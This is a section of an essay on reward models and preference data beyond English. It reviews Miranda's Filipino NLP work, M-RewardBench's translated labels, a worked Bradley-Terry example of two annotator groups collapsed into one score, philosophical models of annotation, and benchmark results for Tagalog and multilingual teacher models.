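### A mostly synthetic mixture

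Miranda's work on preference data supports using synthetic labels by default and paying for human ones where they improve the reward model. This is an inference from several projects, as he hasn't stated the position on the blog. In *Research Work*, he presents HyPER and Tülu 3 as two approaches to collecting good data efficiently, one through the human factors in annotation and the other through data synthesis. He and his colleagues have since taken up the related question of which models should write synthetic instruction data in languages other than English.

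Tülu 3 came out a month after the HyPER paper and used no human preference labels, so Miranda's team didn't follow the hybrid approach. The two results are compatible, because a strong model trained on synthetic labels alone might still have been better with some human labels. Nobody on the Tülu 3 project tested this by adding human labels to the final mixture.

Lambert largely agrees, but his account isn't independent evidence, because he co-led Tülu 3 and cites HyPER. He is more explicit about the history, writing that synthetic data became reliable enough for post-training only with models as good as GPT-4. At the frontier, he says, people still do much of the work before synthetic data is used to scale it up. He considers it outdated to worry that training on model-written text will steadily narrow what models can produce, provided developers filter the data, use several models to write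 it and mix in some human data.

Research on other tasks gives some support for keeping a small share of human data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May gradually replaced human-generated training data with synthetic data on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Performance barely fell until they had replaced 90 per cent of the human data, then dropped severely when they replaced the rest. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained on purely synthetic data. But those examples were whole questions or claims, which contain much more human input than a preference label on two machine-written responses, so the threshold for preference data could be quite different.

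Lambert says no study has mapped the best balance across all domains. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage, which would be odd if a judge could supply the same data for under a cent. He suggests that the advantage may come partly from the prompts or from users' behaviour, as well as from the labels. If so, an academic team that bought human labels for public prompts would be paying for the less valuable part of the data.

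## Reward models and preferences across languages and cultures

Most of the preference data described so far is in English. Miranda raised the question of other languages in July 2024, in a postscript to his lecture at De La Salle University in Manila. He says there that he wants to combine his earlier work on Filipino with his newer research on preference tuning. He thinks the combination raises interesting questions, but he doesn't want conclusions of the form "speakers of language X prefer Y" or "people from country A prefer B".

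He gives no reason, but a plausible one is that speakers of the same language can belong to different cultures, and people who share both a language and a culture still disagree. If 60 per cent of Tagalog speakers in a sample preferred blunt answers, that would not reliably predict what another Tagalog speaker wants.

In his December 2024 post on Filipino NLP, Miranda writes that what is harmless in some cultures may be harmful to Filipinos. He therefore wants Filipino researchers to have a say in how the next multilingual models are trained. He contrasts this with a "sweatshop model", in which employers recruit Filipino annotators to follow guidelines they had no part in writing. His claim about harm is compatible with the July postscript, because cultures can differ about harm even when people within a culture disagree.

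Even so, he puts instruction data ahead of preference data, partly because it costs less. He also argues that researchers can turn datasets from their own fields into questions and answers. The Tülu 3 team, for example, reused a question set about scientific papers that other researchers had built for their own purposes. There was also very little instruction data to start from. The best collection had about 1,460 examples in Tagalog. It had 4.12 million in Cebuano, another Philippine language, but most were translations or came from a Wikipedia edition written largely by a bot.

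The post also invited Filipinos to join a year-long grassroots effort to collect preference data in several languages. The outcome of that effort is unclear. *Filipino NLP Collection*, Miranda's list of his Filipino posts and papers, included no preference dataset as of January 2026. Its newest post, from August 2025, introduces a benchmark. The effort may still have produced data in other languages, which the list doesn't cover.

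Other groups have collected preferences outside English. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89 per cent of its data was in French. For *IndoPref*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues collected 4,099 human preferences on responses to 522 prompts. People wrote the prompts in Indonesian, because datasets translated from English often lack cultural and linguistic authenticity.

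### M-RewardBench

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench*, a multilingual test of reward models, by running the prompts and responses of the English-language RewardBench through Google Translate. They dropped 116 of the 2,985 pairs, including a request for rhymes with "moon" and coding tasks that translated badly, which left 2,869 pairs in each language. *M-RewardBench* covers 23 languages, apparently counting Chinese twice, once for each script. It includes Indonesian and Vietnamese but not Filipino.

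The full results cover 23 models of three types: reward models that score each response, language-model judges, and language models trained with DPO. On average, the judges scored 3 per cent lower in other languages than in English, and the other two types scored more than 8 per cent lower. The worst drop for a judge was 6 per cent, compared with over 13 per cent for each of the other types.

| Model | Type | Average (%) | Best language | Worst language |
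|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 76.6 | Dutch, 77.8 | Korean, 74.3 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scores responses | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO | 68.1 | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Scores responses | 66.9 | Portuguese, 75.2 | Hindi, 56.3 |

Several of the judges are much larger than any of the other models, which could explain part of their advantage. But Gemma 2 is a small judge, and its scores varied by less than four points across languages.

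Among the ten best models, scores fell by about six points each on ordinary chat, trick questions and safety, but by only about two on mathematics and code. One would expect this pattern if the difficulty is the language, since equations and code barely change in translation. The largest losses were on ordinary chat, where URM Llama 3.1's score fell by 20.8 points.

Some of the gap comes from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker translation system, scores were 1 to 3 points lower. Google Translate makes mistakes too, and the team didn't test human translations. The judges lost only about 3 per cent on average compared with English, and bad translation could account for much of that loss.

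### Labels carried over from English

In nearly all of M-RewardBench, the response labelled as better in English is also labelled as better in every other language. The exceptions are 800 pairs about translation into and out of German and Chinese, which use human translators' ratings. Reusing the English labels makes sense for mathematics and code, because a wrong sum is wrong in any language. For tone, tact or safety, it means that the benchmark tests whether a reward model keeps the same preferences in translation, but not whether it captures preferences that differ between languages. If most Indonesian speakers preferred the response labelled as worse, a reward model that had learned this would be marked wrong.

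Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of three languages to choose between the responses in a sample of pairs. After the team filtered and refined the data, the speakers' agreement with the English labels rose from 84.1 to 94.2 per cent of pairs in Hindi, from 86.7 to 95.3 per cent in Indonesian and from 80.0 to 98.0 per cent in Spanish.

The team attributes most of the disagreements to annotators mistakenly choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. It discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety section was meant to test. The higher figures are therefore weak evidence that native speakers share the English preferences.

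This was prescriptive annotation, a reasonable way to check whether a translation had preserved the intended answer. But two months later, Miranda expected cultures to differ on safety, and such a difference would have counted as a mistake under this procedure.

Not every disagreement is cultural, though. One disputed Indonesian pair answers a question about deliberately taking a lot of sleeping pills. One response refuses to help, and the other warns that taking that many can be fatal. Many English speakers might also prefer the warning. To find out whether the difference is cultural, the team would have needed English speakers to judge the same pairs without seeing the labels. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they found some reversed preferences and that the benchmark doesn't explicitly test for cultural preferences.

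### Two groups and one score

Even labels collected from native speakers can hide a disagreement. Take an invented example in which two groups of equal size compare responses A and B. In the first group 90 per cent prefer A, and in the second 30 per cent do. Overall, A wins 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that can't tell the groups apart fits that average, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between its scores is

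r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

If each group were fitted separately, the gap would be ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the first and ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85 for the second. The single score greatly understates the first group's preference for A and ranks the responses the wrong way round for the second. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. A language model trained to maximise this reward would lean towards A for everyone, although 70 per cent of the second group prefers B.

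The result also depends on who gets recruited. If four-fifths of the annotators came from the first group, A would win 78 per cent of comparisons and the gap would rise to about 1.27, even with each group's preferences unchanged.

If the groups wrote their prompts in different languages, a multilingual reward model could learn a separate gap for each. M-RewardBench would then mark it wrong in one of the two languages, because both have the same label. If both groups spoke Tagalog, the language of the prompt wouldn't distinguish them, and the reward model would need other information about the user. This is a practical reason to share Miranda's dislike of conclusions about what speakers of a language prefer.

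A varied group of annotators is also of limited use if the responses they compare are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. If neither response reflects an annotator's values, they can only pick the less bad one, and the label won't show what they wanted. The paper argues for deliberately sampling responses that differ from one another. Its dataset comes from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric.

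### Why annotators' judgments should count

What a developer should do about the two groups depends on why the annotators' opinions matter in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper, describes three possible roles for them:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them.
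- **Evidence:** annotators tell the designers something they don't know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** annotators represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken.

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the split between the groups is noise. If they are evidence about a fact, one group may know more than the other and deserve more weight. If they are evidence about public opinion, the split is the finding, and Coyne says recording a plain "A is better" would be wrong. Under the authority model, the split raises a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but there may be a case for giving a minority extra weight. Coyne also points out that averaging the answers of people recruited to represent different kinds of harm defeats the purpose of recruiting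 them.

Miranda's complaint about the "sweatshop model" is, in these terms, an objection to treating Filipino annotators as extensions of a foreign employer. His call for Filipinos to have a say sounds like a claim to authority, which Coyne thinks annotators have only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to defer to them. Filipino researchers who join a grassroots project are not such a sample.

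The evidence model supports Miranda better. Coyne notes that people are often best placed to foresee how something will harm them, so annotators need to be varied even if they don't match the population. That is a good reason to consult Filipinos about harm in the Philippines. But the evidence model gives them less power than Miranda seems to want, because a developer can weigh what they say against other evidence and reach a different conclusion.

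### Testing models in Filipino

Miranda's plan for Filipino also requires models that work in the language, and he had begun testing them in August 2023. For *Do large language models work on Tagalog?*, he gave eight language models English instructions without examples and compared them with smaller models trained on labelled Tagalog text. The tasks were sorting tweets about dengue fever, spotting hate speech in election tweets and marking names in news reports. The table gives F1 scores for three of the language models and for the best of the smaller ones.

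| Model | Dengue tweets | Hate speech | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 73.9 | 53.1 |
| Claude 1 | 35.9 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Miranda's supervised model | 72.5 | 78.3 | 90.3 |

Miranda offers two explanations. A model can produce fluent text without understanding it, and Tagalog makes up only 0.0073 per cent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used for training. A third explanation is probably that the language models didn't know the annotators' rules. The supervised model had learned from examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the prompt for names defined each category in a few words, so a language model could lose points even if it understood the Tagalog. GPT-4's hate speech score is also hard to explain by the language alone, since GPT-3.5 did far better. GPT-4 may have distinguished insults from hate speech differently.

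He concluded that such models were more useful for helping annotators than for replacing a trained classifier, the same view he took of GPT-3 that year.

Two years later, *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on cultural knowledge, reading comprehension, text generation and traditional language-processing tasks in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.23 per cent, while the best model built for Southeast Asian languages scored 61.07 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But FilBench gives Filipino researchers a way to find out, which Miranda had asked for in 2024.

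### Choosing a model to write training data

*Polyglot Teachers* covers the instruction data that Miranda wanted first, rather than preferences. Miranda and colleagues had ten language models, called teachers, each produce 10,500 pairs of prompts and responses in each of six languages: Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. The teachers wrote a third of the pairs from scratch, translated English prompts and answered them for another third, and answered existing prompts for the rest.

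A teacher's score combines the quality of its data with the performance of its students, the smaller models that learn from that data. The measures of data quality are the variety of the prompts and responses, how predictable the responses are to the untrained student, and a rating from a language-model judge. The students take tests of cultural knowledge, mathematics and chat, and the paper reports how far each has closed the gap between the untrained model and a reference model:

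gap recovered = (student − untrained) / (reference − untrained).

If the untrained model scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 55, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the other two. The chat test is M-RewardBench, so part of a teacher's score depends on whether its students reproduce preferences translated from English.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
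| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.461 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 |
| IBM Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 |

Size was a poor guide to teaching quality across model families. Gemma 3 4B was a much better teacher than Llama 3.1 70B, and a statistical test showed no significant link between size and score. With only nine models of known size, though, the test could easily have missed one. In each of the three families with more than one model, the larger models scored higher, so the larger model still looks like the safer choice for a developer choosing within a family.

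The best teacher, Gemma 3 27B, also scored much higher in some languages than others, with 1.655 in German and 0.145 in Arabic. Across the six languages, scores tended to be higher for those with more text in Common Crawl. Its Arabic score rose to 0.802 when it only answered existing prompts. Miranda and colleagues suggest that writing new prompt-response pairs works better in languages such as German, where the examples given to the teacher are better.

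They then tried their advice on Tagalog, which wasn't one of the six languages. They trained a small Gemma model on 10,000 examples and tested it on FilBench. It scored 47.24 when trained on public Tagalog data, 47.67 on data from GPT-4o mini, and 49.52 on data made following their advice, with Gemma 3 27B as the teacher. Using 25,000 examples instead added only 0.21 points.

One author, a native speaker, also rated 50 examples from each of three teachers on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which teacher had written them. Gemma 3 27B scored 4.10 for fluency and 4.22 for cultural accuracy. Aya Expanse scored higher than GPT-4o mini on cultural accuracy (3.32 to 2.74) but lower on fluency (2.48 to 2.80). These are one person's ratings of how well the models write Tagalog. Testing whether Gemma could also pick the answer that Tagalog speakers prefer would take the kind of preference data that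 Miranda set out to collect in 2024.
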